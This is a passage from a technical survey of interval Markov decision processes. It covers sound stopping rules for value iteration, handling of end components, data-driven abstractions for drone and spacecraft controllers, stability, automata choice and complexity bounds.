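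Wu and Koutsoukos proved in 2008 that iteration from 0 converges for reachability in interval MDPs. They also state that the number of steps is polynomial in the size of the model, but this can't be right in general, because adding one state at each end of the row roughly doubles the number of updates needed for a given precision.

### Closing the gap from both sides

The remedy is to compute both columns and stop when they are close enough. Haddad and Monmege call this interval iteration, after the interval between the two bounds on the answer. The method was first meant for ordinary MDPs. On the row of 21 states, their program took 10,548 updates to show that the probability lies between 0.4995 and 0.5005.

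Iteration from above can get stuck, however. Suppose a robot at a barrier can either wait, which changes nothing, or dash, which reaches the goal with probability between 0.1 and 0.3 and otherwise ends in the trap. Against a hostile nature, the robot's best chance of reaching the goal is 0.1. The update is *v*′ = max(*v*, 0.1). Starting from 0, it reaches the right answer in one step, but starting from 1, it stays at 1, because a robot that always waits never enters the trap. Every number from 0.1 to 1 solves the equation *v* = max(*v*, 0.1).

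The cause is the end component formed by the barrier and the action of waiting. In larger models, the robot may move around a set of states forever without reaching the goal, and the values in that set can support each other in the same way. Model checkers usually begin by removing the states whose probability is exactly 0 or 1, but the barrier state has value 0.1, so this step doesn't remove it.

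Haddad and Monmege instead change the model before iterating. If the controller maximises, they merge each maximal end component into a single state and delete the actions that can't leave it. At the barrier, this removes the option to wait, so both iterations give 0.1 after one update. The change is harmless because a robot that waits forever never reaches the goal, and one that waits before gambling gains nothing. If the controller minimises, they merge all end components that don't contain the goal into one losing state, because the controller can stay in any of them forever.

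After this change, every run ends in one of the final states with probability 1, whatever the controller does. The equations have only one solution, so both iterations converge to it. Haddad and Monmege also bound the number of updates. Let η be the smallest positive probability in the model, and let *I* be a number of steps within which every state has a chance of at least η^*I* of reaching a final state. The gap is at most (1 − η^*I*)^*n* after *nI* updates. For the row of 21 states, η is 1/2 and *I* is 10, so the bound for a gap of 0.001 is about 70,700 updates, nearly seven times the number needed.

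Haddad and Monmege extend the method to interval MDPs, but only with the controller and nature on the same side. Their algorithm finds the end components with the same test on the bounds as the best-case procedure of Weininger and colleagues. Some actions can either stay inside a component or leave it, depending on the probabilities. If the chance of leaving could be arbitrarily small, the iteration from above could get stuck again. At a vertex, however, every probability is a multiple of 1/*d*, where *d* is a common denominator of the action's bounds, so any positive chance of leaving is at least 1/*d*. Haddad and Monmege therefore replace the action with several copies, one for each exit, and raise the lower bound for that exit to 1/*d*.

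### A hostile nature

In 2023, Grand-Clément, Petrik and Vieille described the lack of a stopping rule for a hostile nature as an open question. Meggendorfer and colleagues answered it for models in which nature can change the probabilities but not which outcomes are possible. An interval MDP meets this condition if every possible transition has a lower bound above zero. The end components then depend only on the controller's actions, so their algorithm can merge them as in an ordinary MDP. It then runs the robust update from below and from above until the gap between the two values is small enough. Bahmani and colleagues also keep an upper and a lower value for such models, and use a contraction factor to bring the upper one down.

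If lower bounds may be zero, nature can trap the controller in part of an end component, and the component's states may have different values. For this case, Meggendorfer and colleagues have a method that gives guarantees without building the full game, but only for some objectives.

Their program usually uses optimistic value iteration, which guesses upper bounds from the lower ones and then checks them, instead of starting the upper bounds at 1. For the two-route robot, the fourth lower value is 0.7112, so the program might guess 0.7212. One update turns this into 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.7212, about 0.716, which is below the guess. This proves that 0.7212 is an upper bound, because iteration from 0 starts below the guess and can never pass it, since a higher input to the update never gives a lower output.

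For the row of 21 states, the same check shows that the iteration stopped too early. Adding 0.01 to the values after ten updates gives 0.51 for the state next to the goal, 0.26 for the state after that and about 0.011 for the middle state. The update raises 0.26 to about 0.2605, so the check fails and the iteration has to continue.

### The experiments of Meggendorfer and colleagues

Meggendorfer and colleagues wrote a prototype in Java and first checked it on ten small models whose values they could derive by hand. They then compared it with three methods for computing the long-run average reward, or the average reward per step over an infinite run. RPPI, by Chatterjee and colleagues, is a policy iteration method that builds the vertex game. RVI and RRVI are value iteration methods by Wang and colleagues. All three came from the same Python program.

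The test models came from Chatterjee and colleagues. In the contamination models, nature can replace part of each distribution with another one. The frozen-lake models are square grids of slippery ice. They come in one version where every policy leads to a single long-run pattern (U) and another where there may be several (M). The times are in seconds and exclude the time spent building the model. The time limit was 15 minutes, and a dash means the method doesn't support the model.

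| Model | New method | RVI | RRVI | RPPI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Contamination, 50 states | under 1 | 223 | under 1 | 30 |
| Contamination, 75 states | under 1 | 700 | under 1 | 70 |
| Contamination, 100 states | under 1 | out of memory | out of memory | out of memory |
| Contamination, 125 states | 1 | out of memory | out of memory | out of memory |
| Lake 10 × 10, U | under 1 | – | over 900 | 7 |
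| Lake 10 × 10, M | under 1 | – | – | 26 |
| Lake 15 × 15, U | under 1 | – | over 900 | 136 |
| Lake 15 × 15, M | 2 | – | – | over 900 |
| Lake 100 × 100, U | 6 | – | over 900 | over 900 |
| Lake 100 × 100, M | 12 | – | – | over 900 |

The new method was faster even though the program stopped RVI and RRVI when they were close enough to the correct value, using information a real user wouldn't have. The older program took 200 seconds to build the game for the 100 × 100 U lake before it started solving.

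Meggendorfer and colleagues attribute the difference partly to inefficient code, but mainly to the exponential size of the game. The lake models are weak evidence that the game's size is the main cause, because a move in the standard version of frozen lake has at most three outcomes, so its interval bounds give at most six vertices. The comparison shows that the new program is much faster, but not how much of the speedup comes from avoiding the game and how much from better code.

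The comparison with PRISM better shows how much extra computation a guarantee requires, since PRISM also works directly on the intervals. Meggendorfer and colleagues added intervals to existing benchmark models and used total reward as the objective. Their program had to prove a precision of 10⁻⁶, while PRISM stopped when its values changed little.

| Model | New method (s) | PRISM (s) | Actions | States |
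| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| lake_swarm | 60 | 68 | 82,944 | 20,736 |
| frozenlake | 52 | 25 | 90,000 | 22,500 |
| firewire | 78 | 111 | 92,144 | 46,878 |
| brp | 88 | 40 | 217,155 | 217,155 |

The new method was faster on two models and took a little over twice as long on the other two, about the slowdown one would expect from computing two bounds instead of one. PRISM's answers agreed with the guaranteed ones on all four models, so its stopping rule caused no errors here. In tests with other kinds of uncertainty sets, the new program solved models with over a million states in under a minute.

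### Replacing the iteration with a linear program

Puggelli, Li and colleagues (2013), in *Polynomial-Time Verification of PCTL Properties of MDPs with Convex Uncertainties*, avoid the stopping problem by not iterating over the model. For an ordinary MDP, the highest probabilities of reaching a target are the smallest numbers *x*(*s*) such that each *x*(*s*) is at least the average of *x* after every action, and a linear program can find them. With a helpful nature, *x*(*s*) must be at least the highest average that any consistent distribution gives, which would require one constraint for every vertex of the set of consistent distributions.

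Puggelli and colleagues replace these constraints using duality, a standard technique in optimisation that turns a maximum into a minimum. For intervals, the idea can be written with one extra number *c* for each state and action. If *l* and *u* are the lower and upper bounds, then for every consistent distribution and every *c*,

average of *x* ≤ *c* + sum of *u*(*s*′) · (*x*(*s*′) − *c*) over next states with *x*(*s*′) > *c* − sum of *l*(*s*′) · (*c* − *x*(*s*′)) over next states with *x*(*s*′) < *c*.

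The right-hand side gives each outcome better than *c* its upper bound and each outcome worse than *c* its lower bound. It equals the highest average if *c* is the value of the outcome at which the greedy procedure runs out of probability. On the robot's long route with a helpful nature, that outcome is the return to *s*. If *s* has value 0.95, then *c* = 0.95 gives 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.05 − 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.9425, which is the highest average. Choosing *c* = 0.5 instead gives 1.055, which is a valid but useless upper limit.

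The linear program can include *c* as a variable. Because the program minimizes *x*, its solution uses a *c* that keeps the limit as low as possible. A few extra variables for each outcome replace the exponentially many vertices, so the program can be solved in polynomial time. PCTL formulas without step limits can therefore be checked in polynomial time too. For formulas with a step limit, the running time of Puggelli and colleagues' method also grows in proportion to the step limit. Chen and colleagues published their polynomial-time result for interval Markov chains in the same year.

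Their method has the controller and nature either both maximise or both minimise the probability, because a PCTL formula has to hold for all behaviours of both. For the two-route robot, it finds the highest probability, 0.95, and the lowest, 0.6, but not the 5/7 that the controller can guarantee. Finding that guarantee would require *x*(*s*) to be at least a minimum over distributions, which isn't a convex constraint. The method does find the worst case for a fixed controller policy. Like Meggendorfer and colleagues' main algorithm, it assumes that nature can't make a possible transition impossible.

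In one of Puggelli and colleagues' case studies, several processes toss coins and update a shared counter until they agree on one of two values. A parameter *R* determines how far the counter must move before a process decides. With fair coins, the lowest probability that all processes choose a given value rises towards 0.5 as *R* grows. Puggelli and colleagues then let one of four processes use a coin that may be biased. When its probability of heads could differ from 0.5 by 1%, to between 0.495 and 0.505, the lowest probability soon began to fall as *R* grew. When the possible difference was 15%, the lowest probability quickly fell to 0. They suggest that a larger *R* makes the protocol run longer, which gives the faulty process more opportunities to prevent agreement.

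In another case study, a device joining a home network has to find an unused address before a deadline. Uncertainty about lost messages and the choice of address raised the highest probability of failure by a factor of up to about 15.

They also compared running times on the coin protocol, although PRISM solved an easier version without uncertainty. With two processes and *R* = 128, the linear program took 2.1 seconds and PRISM took 196. With four processes and *R* = 2, the linear program took 8.3 seconds and PRISM took 1 second. On the largest model, with 14.2 million states and transitions, PRISM finished in 31 minutes but the linear program exceeded the one-hour limit. The linear program's time depends mainly on the size of the model, whereas value iteration also slows down when runs take long to finish, as they do in the coin protocol with a large *R* and on the row of 21 states.

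### What the software guarantees

PRISM and Storm both offer interval iteration for ordinary MDPs, and *Sound Value Iteration* used it in both. Storm also offers optimistic value iteration. For Orchard with a fair die, Volk and colleagues measured 0.018 seconds for that method and 0.015 seconds for standard value iteration, so the check added only 0.003 seconds. Policy iteration took 0.24 seconds. All three gave 0.63136 to five decimal places. When Volk and colleagues loosened Storm's precision from the default 10⁻⁶ to 0.1, the result fell to 0.5815.

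The guarantees don't automatically carry over to interval MDPs. Meggendorfer and colleagues found that PRISM solves these models using value iteration without a guaranteed stopping rule, and requires the intervals' lower bounds to be above zero. In Storm, a user selects a "cooperative" or "robust" setting to get the best or worst case. Volk and colleagues give no error bounds for the figures 0.7961 and 0.4315, and describe Storm's support for such models as still under development.

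*IntervalMDP.jl* (2024) presents a Julia package that uses robust value iteration with the greedy step. The package can run on graphics processors, which speed up the many independent updates. If the property has a step limit, such as reaching the goal within 50 moves, the package needs exactly 50 rounds of updates, so there is no question of when to stop. Without a limit, Meggendorfer and colleagues say that its stopping rule gives no guarantee. They couldn't compare its speed with their own program's because the package ran out of memory while loading each of the four models they had used for PRISM.

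*IMPaCT* (2024) describes a tool that builds interval MDPs from continuous systems and iterates from both 0 and 1 to get lower and upper bounds, which doubles the computation. When such a tool stops, the true value lies between the two bounds, apart from rounding error. But if it doesn't handle end components first, a state like the one at the barrier can keep the bounds apart forever.

Rounding is a separate source of error. A computer stores probabilities with limited precision, so a rounded bound may fall on the wrong side of the true value. *A Formally Verified IEEE 754 Floating-Point Implementation of Interval Iteration for MDPs* (2025) addresses this for ordinary MDPs, with proofs checked by the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL. The proofs cover both the iteration and the merging of end components.

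## Drone and shuttle controllers: intervals that may include zero

Engineers rarely know the exact distribution of the wind gusts that push a drone off course, but they may have a record of past disturbances. A program can turn this record into an interval MDP and find a policy for steering the real drone that does well even under the worst probabilities the intervals allow. The difficulty of finding this policy depends largely on whether the interval for a possible transition can include zero.

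### From disturbances to intervals

Badings, Romao and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Control for Dynamical Systems With Non-Gaussian Noise via Formal Abstractions*, assume that engineers know how the drone moves but not the distribution of the noise that disturbs it. In their simplest example, the drone flies along a line, and its state is its position *p* and velocity *v*. A thrust *u* between −4 and 4 changes these to *p* + *v* + *u*/2 and *v* + *u*, and noise then shifts both.

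The program divides the possible positions and velocities into boxes. Each box becomes a state of the interval MDP, and one more state stands for everything outside the boxes. Each action aims for the centre of one box. A single thrust can't set both position and velocity, so the program combines two time steps into one. For example, a drone at rest at position 0 can come to rest at position 2 with a thrust of 2 followed by a thrust of −2.

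An action is available in a box only if, without noise, the drone could reach the target from every point in the box. In the box where position and velocity are both between −0.5 and 0.5, the drone can come to rest at position 2 from every point. It can also come to rest at position 3 if it starts at rest at 0. But if it starts at −0.5 with velocity −0.5, it would need a first thrust of 4.25, which is above the limit, so aiming for position 3 is not an available action in this box.

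Because of this strict rule, the drone always ends up at the target plus noise, wherever in the box it started. All points in a box therefore have the same transition probabilities. The program can also reuse the same noise samples for every action by shifting them to the action's target and counting how many land in each box.

With 100 samples and a confidence of at least 99% for each interval, the formula of Badings and colleagues gives these results:

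| Samples landing in the box | Probability interval |
| --- | --- |
| 60 | 0.40 to 0.78 |
| 1 | 0.0000005 to 0.12 |
| 0 | 0 to 0.09 |

The first interval is much wider than the standard 95% interval of about 0.5 to 0.7, partly because the formula divides the permitted error by the number of samples. The second shows that a single hit is enough to make the lower bound positive.

If no sample lands in a box, Badings and colleagues assume that its probability is exactly 0 instead of using the interval in the last row. This makes the model smaller and ensures that every remaining transition has a lower bound above zero. But the confidence formula doesn't justify the assumption. If a box has a true probability of 0.001, 100 samples will all miss it about 90% of the time.

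### The guarantee for the real system

If all the intervals are correct, the real transition probabilities are among the choices open to nature, so a policy that succeeds with probability at least 0.75 against a hostile nature also succeeds with at least that probability on the real drone. The intervals may be wrong if the noise samples were unrepresentative, so the guarantee holds only with a certain confidence. Badings and colleagues bound the probability that any interval is wrong by adding up the error probabilities allowed for each distinct interval.

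In one case study, a satellite has to dock with another while avoiding a third. The model has 158,125 boxes. The probability of landing in a box depends only on the box's position relative to the target, so about 6.4 million different intervals are enough. For an overall confidence of 95%, each interval may be wrong with probability at most 7.86 × 10⁻⁹. Using 3,200 noise samples gave 95% confidence that the policy would succeed with probability at least 0.56. The policy succeeded in 74% of simulated runs.

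In the drone case study, the drone must fly past obstacles and reach a goal within 64 time steps with probability at least 0.75. The guaranteed probability reached this threshold with 3,200 samples. However, Badings and colleagues permitted an error of 0.01 for each interval in a model with 25,515 boxes. By their formula, these errors add up to more than 255, so the theorem gives no overall confidence for this model.

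The evidence for the drone therefore comes from simulation. Badings and colleagues simulated 10,000 flights for each number of samples, and the success rate was consistently at least as high as the rate computed from the interval MDP. They also built an ordinary MDP that used the observed frequencies as exact probabilities. Its policies did much worse in simulation than this MDP predicted. The controller chose a short, narrow passage when turbulence was low and a longer, safer route when it was high.

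### Unknown dynamics

*Data-Driven Abstraction and Synthesis for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Dynamics* (Nazeri, Badings and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that works even if engineers don't know how the system moves. They need only recorded moves and a Lipschitz constant, which limits how far apart two moves can end if they start close together and the noise is the same. Given one recorded move, engineers can draw a ball around its end point that contains the end points of all moves from the same box with the same control input and noise.

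The program counts the balls that lie entirely inside a box to get the lower bound on the probability of reaching it, and the balls that touch the box to get the upper bound. If some balls touch the box but none fits inside, the interval starts at 0.

This can easily happen. In Nazeri and colleagues' example of a car in a maze, shifting the starting point by one metre shifts the end point by one metre. Even for a move that starts in the middle of a square box, the ball must be at least as wide as the box to cover every other starting point, so it can't fit inside a box of the same size unless the two coincide exactly. Their first attempt used undivided boxes and gave no useful guarantee. Dividing each box into nine cells made the balls smaller and gave a useful policy. Building the 144-box model from 200 million samples took 72 minutes, and solving it took less than a second. They allowed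 an error probability of 0.05/10,000 for each of the 8,199 transitions, which gives an overall confidence of at least 95%.

Points in the same box can now have different transition probabilities, so nature must be able to change its choice at each visit, as with the merged states discussed earlier. Nazeri and colleagues prove that the guarantee carries over to the real system for every measurable property of infinite runs, including all omega-regular properties.

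*DARSY* (Badings, Gracia and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool based on this method that doesn't treat unseen transitions as impossible. The upper bound is above zero even for a box that no sample reached, so an unrestricted model would let nature assign some probability to every box. DARSY avoids this by drawing two batches of samples. It uses the first to identify a group of likely boxes, and the second to compute intervals for those boxes and for landing outside the group, which counts as failure. The result is still valid because the batches are independent and counting extra outcomes as failures can only lower the computed probability. But if no sample in the second batch lands outside the group, the interval for failure starts at 0.

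DARSY can accept intervals that include zero because it handles only properties that a run can fulfil in finitely many steps, such as visiting two places in order while avoiding obstacles. These are reachability problems on the product of the model and an automaton. DARSY does not handle requirements to patrol forever.

Other methods also build intervals from data. Jackson, Frew and Laurenti (2021), in *Strategy Synthesis for Partially-known Switched Stochastic Systems*, learn the unknown part of the motion with Gaussian process regression, a statistical method that bounds its error, and widen the intervals to allow for that error. Zhang and Soudjani (2025), in *Non-parametric Formal Synthesis of Unknown Stochastic Systems*, estimate the probability density of the next state by smoothing the recorded data. They guarantee that as the amount of data *n* grows, the error in *d* dimensions shrinks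 in proportion to *n*^(−1/(3+*d*)). For a six-dimensional drone model, halving the error would take 2⁹ = 512 times as much data.

### Stable models

Bahmani and colleagues call an interval MDP stable if every transition has either a lower bound above zero or an upper bound of zero. They class the models produced by Badings and colleagues' 2023 method as stable and note that those of Nazeri and colleagues may not be. They also expect models learned by reinforcement learning to be stable, because every observed transition gets a positive probability. But an unobserved transition may still be possible, so a stable model often depends on assuming that some transitions cannot happen.

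The "constant-support assumption" of Meggendorfer and colleagues is that nature can't change which outcomes are possible. Every stable interval MDP satisfies it, but an unstable one can too if its stated bounds are loose. Suppose an action leads to the goal with probability between 0 and 0.5 and to a trap with probability between 0.5 and 0.6. The goal's lower bound is 0, but its probability can never be below 0.4, because the trap's is at most 0.6. Replacing the 0 with 0.4 makes the model stable without changing which distributions are consistent with it.

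Constant support is a reasonable assumption when engineers know which transitions exist and only need to estimate their probabilities. Meggendorfer and colleagues show that it is even enough to know the smallest positive transition probability. If that probability is 0.001, for example, nature can't make a possible transition less likely than that.

In a stable model, nature can't change which transitions are possible. Suppose every possible transition has probability at least 0.01 and the controller can keep the drone inside an end component. If some route of five transitions leads to the charger, each attempt succeeds with probability at least 0.01⁵. Nature can delay the drone for a long time, but if the drone keeps trying, it reaches the charger with probability 1, and after each visit it returns with probability 1. In an unstable model, nature could remove the route, as it did to trap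 the six-cell robot.

The controller can therefore win with probability 1 exactly when it can do so in an ordinary MDP with the same graph. Bahmani and colleagues choose any consistent distribution for each state and action and analyse the resulting MDP.

Other probabilities still depend on nature's choices, but computing them reduces to a reachability problem. With probability 1, a winning run eventually stays in an end component that meets the acceptance condition, so the controller can win with probability 1 from any state in that component. The probability of winning is therefore at most the probability of reaching the almost-sure winning region, the set of states from which the controller can win with probability 1. The controller achieves this bound by maximizing its probability of reaching the region and then following a strategy that wins with probability 1 from there.

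### Winning without reaching the winning region

This reduction can fail if intervals include zero. Bahmani and colleagues show this with a Büchi condition, a parity condition that uses only the colours 1 and 2. A run wins if it visits states of colour 2, called accepting states, infinitely often.

The following four-state model reproduces the probabilities in their example. The accepting states are *v*₂ and *v*₄. Both *v*₃ and *v*₄ are final, so reaching *v*₄ means winning and reaching *v*₃ means losing. In *v*₂, the controller has two actions:

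- Action *b* leads to *v*₄ with probability 1/3 and to *v*₃ with probability 2/3.
- Action *a* leads back to *v*₂ or on to *v*₁, and each probability can be anywhere from 0 to 1. From *v*₁, the run moves to *v*₄ with probability 2/3 and to *v*₃ with probability 1/3.

The almost-sure winning region contains only *v*₄. If the controller aims only to reach *v*₄, action *a* is useless, because nature can send the run back to *v*₂ every time. Action *b* is then the best choice and reaches *v*₄ with probability 1/3.

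But the controller does better by always playing *a*, which guarantees that it wins with probability at least 2/3. If nature keeps sending the run back, the run visits *v*₂ infinitely often and the controller wins. If nature ever lets the run move to *v*₁, the controller wins with probability 2/3.

Ordinary value iteration also goes wrong here. If *v* is the value of *v*₂, the update is

*v*′ = max(1/3, min(*v*, 2/3)).

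Starting from 0, the value rises to 1/3 and stays there. Every number from 1/3 to 2/3 solves the equation, because the equation omits the fact that returning to *v*₂ forever is a win.

Now suppose both outcomes of *a* must have probability at least 0.01, which makes the model stable. If the controller always plays *a*, the run eventually moves to *v*₁ with probability 1. It then reaches *v*₄ with probability 2/3, so the highest probability of reaching the winning region equals the highest probability of winning.

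An unstable model therefore requires solving the full stochastic parity game. In principle, a known construction can turn any such game into a reachability game, but Bahmani and colleagues point out that the construction adds extremely small probabilities and that the target isn't simply the almost-sure winning region.

### Automata that have to guess

Stability also affects which automata an engineer can use. The earlier examples used deterministic automata, but nondeterministic ones can be exponentially smaller. A nondeterministic automaton may have several next states for the same state and letter, and it accepts a word if at least one sequence of choices leads to acceptance. In the product with a model, the controller makes these choices along with its own, and it has to make them without knowing the rest of the run.

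For example, suppose a drone must eventually stay over its landing pad forever. No deterministic Büchi automaton recognises this property, but a nondeterministic one can. It starts in a non-accepting waiting state. At any time it may guess that the drone will never leave the pad again and move to an accepting "committed" state. If the drone then leaves the pad, that run rejects.

In an ordinary MDP, this guess causes no problem because all the probabilities are known. The controller can wait until the drone is in an end component where it can stay over the pad forever, and then make the guess. Bahmani and colleagues call an automaton good-for-MDPs if, for every finite MDP, the highest probability of acceptance in the product equals the highest probability of satisfying the property.

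The same automaton can fail against a hostile nature. Suppose the drone hovers over the pad until a gust blows it off, and at each step while it hovers, nature chooses any gust probability from 0 to 1. Once blown off, the drone returns and locks on, so no gust can move it again. Every run satisfies the property, because the drone leaves the pad at most once.

In the product, however, nature can hold the probability of acceptance to 0 because an opponent, unlike chance, can respond to whether the controller has committed. While the automaton is waiting, nature sends no gust. If the controller commits, nature blows the drone off the pad and the automaton rejects. If the controller never commits, the automaton never reaches its accepting state.

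If a gust and the absence of a gust each always have probability at least 0.01, the model is stable and the problem does not arise. A gust eventually comes with probability 1, so the controller can wait for the drone to lock on before it commits. Bahmani and colleagues show that good-for-MDP automata are correct for all stable interval MDPs.

General interval MDPs require a stricter class, good-for-games automata, because every stochastic game can be encoded as an interval MDP. With these automata, the controller can make every choice correctly from the past alone, even against an opponent. Every deterministic automaton qualifies because it leaves no choices to make. For the landing pad, a deterministic parity automaton only has to remember the last letter, with colour 2 for "over the pad" and colour 3 for "off the pad".

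### Complexity

Bahmani and colleagues first consider whether the controller's best guaranteed probability is exactly 0 or exactly 1. For general interval MDPs, this problem is EXPTIME-complete for properties given as nondeterministic Büchi automata and 2EXPTIME-complete for those given as LTL formulas.

The lower bounds already hold for ordinary MDPs, so intervals don't put the problem in a higher complexity class. Much of the difficulty comes from making the automaton deterministic. By the bound that Bahmani and colleagues use, an automaton with *s* states may need (*s*!)² states after the conversion, which is 14,400 for *s* = 5.

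Stable models don't need this conversion if a good-for-MDP automaton is available. The question can then be answered in time polynomial in the sizes of the model and the automaton. With an arbitrary nondeterministic Büchi automaton, the time is still polynomial in the size of the model but exponential in the size of the automaton.

For general models, Bahmani and colleagues also bound how hard it is to compute the probability itself. One can prove that the controller can't guarantee a probability of 0.9 by guessing a positional policy for nature, which picks one vertex for each product state and action. Fixing that policy leaves an ordinary MDP with a parity condition, which can be solved in polynomial time. If the guess is correct, the whole check takes time polynomial in the size of the interval MDP and exponential in the size of the Büchi automaton. They also place the problem in UEXPTIME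 ∩ coUEXPTIME, so both "yes" and "no" answers have unique certificates that can be checked in exponential time.

### Two algorithms for stable models

Both of Bahmani and colleagues' algorithms start with the product of the model and a good-for-MDP Büchi automaton. They ignore the sizes of the probabilities and assign value 1 to the states from which the controller can win with probability 1. They assign value 0 to states from which it can't reach an accepting end component. They then compute the highest probability of reaching the value-1 states against a hostile nature.

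The first algorithm runs value iteration from below and from above, using the greedy step to resolve nature's choices. End components can keep the upper values from falling, so the algorithm multiplies those values by a factor slightly below 1 in every round. For the robot that can wait at a barrier or dash with a worst-case success probability of 0.1, a factor of 0.99 brings the upper value from 1 to below 0.1 after 230 rounds. Merging the end component, as Meggendorfer and colleagues do, takes one round.

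With the factor, the upper value also no longer bounds the true probability. On the row of 21 states, a run from the middle reaches the goal with probability 1/2. For a factor of 0.99, the upper and lower values meet after about 275 rounds at about 0.08, a valid but very poor lower bound. Bahmani and colleagues prove that a factor close enough to 1 gives any desired precision, but the factor required depends on how long runs take to finish, which the user may not know.

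The second algorithm computes exact values by repeatedly improving nature's policy. It works as follows:

1. Choose any consistent distribution for each state and action.
2. Find the controller's best policy against these distributions, using a linear program for the resulting MDP.
3. For each state and action, replace nature's distribution with the one that is worst for the controller under the current values.
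4. Repeat the second and third steps until the values stop falling.

In the two-route delivery robot example, suppose nature starts with the vertices that help the controller most. The controller takes the short route and gets a value of 0.95. Nature then switches to (0.6, 0.4) on the short route and (0.5, 0.2, 0.3) on the long route, and the controller responds by taking the long route, which gives 5/7. Nature has no better reply, so 5/7 is the value of the game. In general, the algorithm always finishes because the values never rise from one round to the next and nature has finitely many vertices.

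Most strategy improvement algorithms for interval MDPs improve the controller's policy instead and compute nature's best response in each round. The linear program of Puggelli and colleagues finds the worst case for a fixed policy in a stable model without listing the vertices, contrary to Bahmani and colleagues' argument that computing nature's response requires an exponentially large linear program with one variable for every vertex. Improving nature's policy is still simpler, because each round needs only an ordinary MDP solver and the greedy step.

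### Drone and shuttle experiments

Bahmani and colleagues tested both algorithms on drone models and on models of a spacecraft that has to follow a planned path. They built the models with the software from the 2023 drone study and checked that each one was stable.

| Benchmark | States | Transitions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Drone | 787 to 2,430 | 0.52 to 14.9 million |
| Shuttle | 3,200 to 7,200 | 1 to 6 million |

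The drone models are much coarser than the original, which has 25,515 boxes, but they have many transitions for their size, with about 6,100 per state in the largest. Each test ran in Python with eight processor cores and 64 GB of memory.

The properties ranged from reaching the goal once to reaching it infinitely often. Computing the almost-sure winning region took relatively little time, and most of the running time was spent computing probabilities for the remaining states. Running times grew with the number of transitions and the complexity of the property. One of the slowest properties to check required the drone to reach the goal area, stay there forever and never enter a deadlock.

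On a 1,600-state model where the goal must be reached infinitely often, strategy improvement reached its final values after about five rounds. Value iteration needed more rounds but converged to the same values, so its contraction factor caused no visible error in this case. Bahmani and colleagues are inconsistent about which algorithm is faster. In the main text they say total running times were similar, with strategy improvement sometimes slower, but in the appendix they say it was faster on every drone model.

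The experiments show that the algorithms can handle stable models with millions of transitions. Bahmani and colleagues don't compare nondeterministic automata with deterministic ones, so it's unclear how much time the nondeterministic ones save. Several of the properties, such as reaching the goal infinitely often, also have very small deterministic automata.

They also tested four properties from a class called GR(1), which require certain things to happen infinitely often if certain assumptions hold infinitely often. One example is "if the drone is infinitely often not in deadlock, it visits both the goal and its starting region infinitely often". A drone that enters deadlock and never leaves it satisfies all four properties, because their assumptions are then false. A high probability for one of these properties therefore doesn't guarantee a successful flight unless the engineer also requires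 the drone to avoid deadlock.

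## How large the game becomes and when it is worth building

The vertex game gives nature one move for every vertex, so its size depends mostly on how many outcomes each action can have. With three outcomes per action, the game is only a few times larger than the interval MDP, but with 21, a single action can have almost four million vertices. Algorithms published in 2026 compute exact worst-case probabilities without listing the vertices, but solving the game can still be faster when actions have few outcomes.

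### Counting vertices

Suppose an action has 2*k* + 1 possible outcomes, each with a probability between 1/(4*k* + 2) and 3/(4*k* + 2). An engineer would get these intervals by estimating that all outcomes are equally likely and allowing an error of half the estimate. At a vertex, at most one probability lies strictly between its bounds, so the probabilities sum to 1 only if *k* outcomes are at the lower bound, *k* are at the upper bound, and the remaining one has probability 1/(2*k* + 1). There are 2*k* + 1 ways to choose the remaining outcome and C(2*k*, *k*) ways to choose which *k* of the others are at the upper bound, so the number of vertices is (2*k* + 1) · C(2*k*, *k*).

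| *k* | Outcomes | Vertices |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 3 | 6 |
| 5 | 11 | 2,772 |
| 10 | 21 | 3,879,876 |

Bahmani and colleagues misprint the denominator of the intervals in this example as 2*k* + 2. With that denominator, the probabilities they list for a vertex don't add up to 1. The intervals would also have only 2*k* + 1 vertices, because the lower bounds leave too little probability to raise even one outcome to its upper bound.

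This is the most vertices an action with 2*k* + 1 outcomes can have, so three outcomes produce at most 6 and five produce at most 30. Wide intervals don't necessarily produce many vertices. If an action has 21 outcomes and each can have any probability from 0 to 1, there are only 21 vertices, each of which makes one outcome certain.

If a model has 100 states with three actions each, and every action has three outcomes and six vertices, the game has 100 controller squares, 300 nature squares and 1,800 chance squares. If every action instead has 21 outcomes with the intervals above, the interval MDP has 6,300 pairs of bounds, but the game has more than 1.1 billion squares.

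### Answers that are easy to check

Weininger and colleagues give a worst-case time bound that is exponential in the size of the game, and therefore doubly exponential in the size of the interval MDP. This bound overstates the problem's difficulty, because only nature's part of the game grows. The controller has the same positional policies in both.

In August 2026, Asadi and colleagues gave a much better bound for parity conditions. They proved that the threshold problem, deciding whether the worst-case probability is at least a given number, is in both NP and coNP. This means that every "yes" or "no" answer has a short certificate that a program can check in polynomial time.

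The delivery robot with two routes, whose worst-case probability is 5/7, illustrates the certificates. The policy of always taking the long route is enough to prove that the robot can guarantee at least 0.7. Fixing that policy leaves nature as the only player, and a program can compute nature's best reply in polynomial time. One vertex for each route, (0.6, 0.4) for the short one and (0.5, 0.2, 0.3) for the long one, is enough to prove that the robot can't guarantee 0.75. Fixing these vertices leaves an ordinary MDP, in which the robot's best probability is 5/7.

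The second certificate stays short even if there are millions of vertices, because it lists only one vertex for each state and action. With intervals, all but at most one of the probabilities at a vertex equal a bound of their interval. Asadi and colleagues show that vertices also have short descriptions in any other uncertainty set defined by linear inequalities.

This argument requires a parity condition. Under some Rabin conditions, nature's best reply needs memory, so a list with one vertex per pair can't describe it. The argument also assumes that the model's states are already coloured. The bound of Bahmani and colleagues for general interval MDPs uses similar certificates but is exponential because it also accounts for making an automaton deterministic.

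Because the threshold problem is in both NP and coNP, it is not NP-hard unless NP = coNP, which most complexity theorists doubt. But membership in both classes doesn't provide a polynomial-time algorithm, because the algorithm would also have to find the certificates.

### Nature's best reply as a flow

To check a "yes" certificate, a program has to find nature's best reply to a fixed policy, which is the worst-case problem for an interval Markov chain. Asadi and colleagues first solve it for safety properties, which require the run to avoid certain bad states forever.

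Their method treats probability as a fluid. One unit enters at the initial state and flows along the transitions until it reaches a state whose outcome is settled, either because the run is safe from there whatever nature does or because nature can make it fail with probability 1. For every unsettled state *s*, let *x*(*s*) be the expected number of visits to *s*, and let *f*(*s*, *s*′) be the expected number of moves from *s* to *s*′. If *l* and *u* are the bounds on the probability of that move, the flow must satisfy three conditions:

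- *x*(*s*) equals the total flow into *s* from unsettled states, plus 1 if *s* is the initial state.
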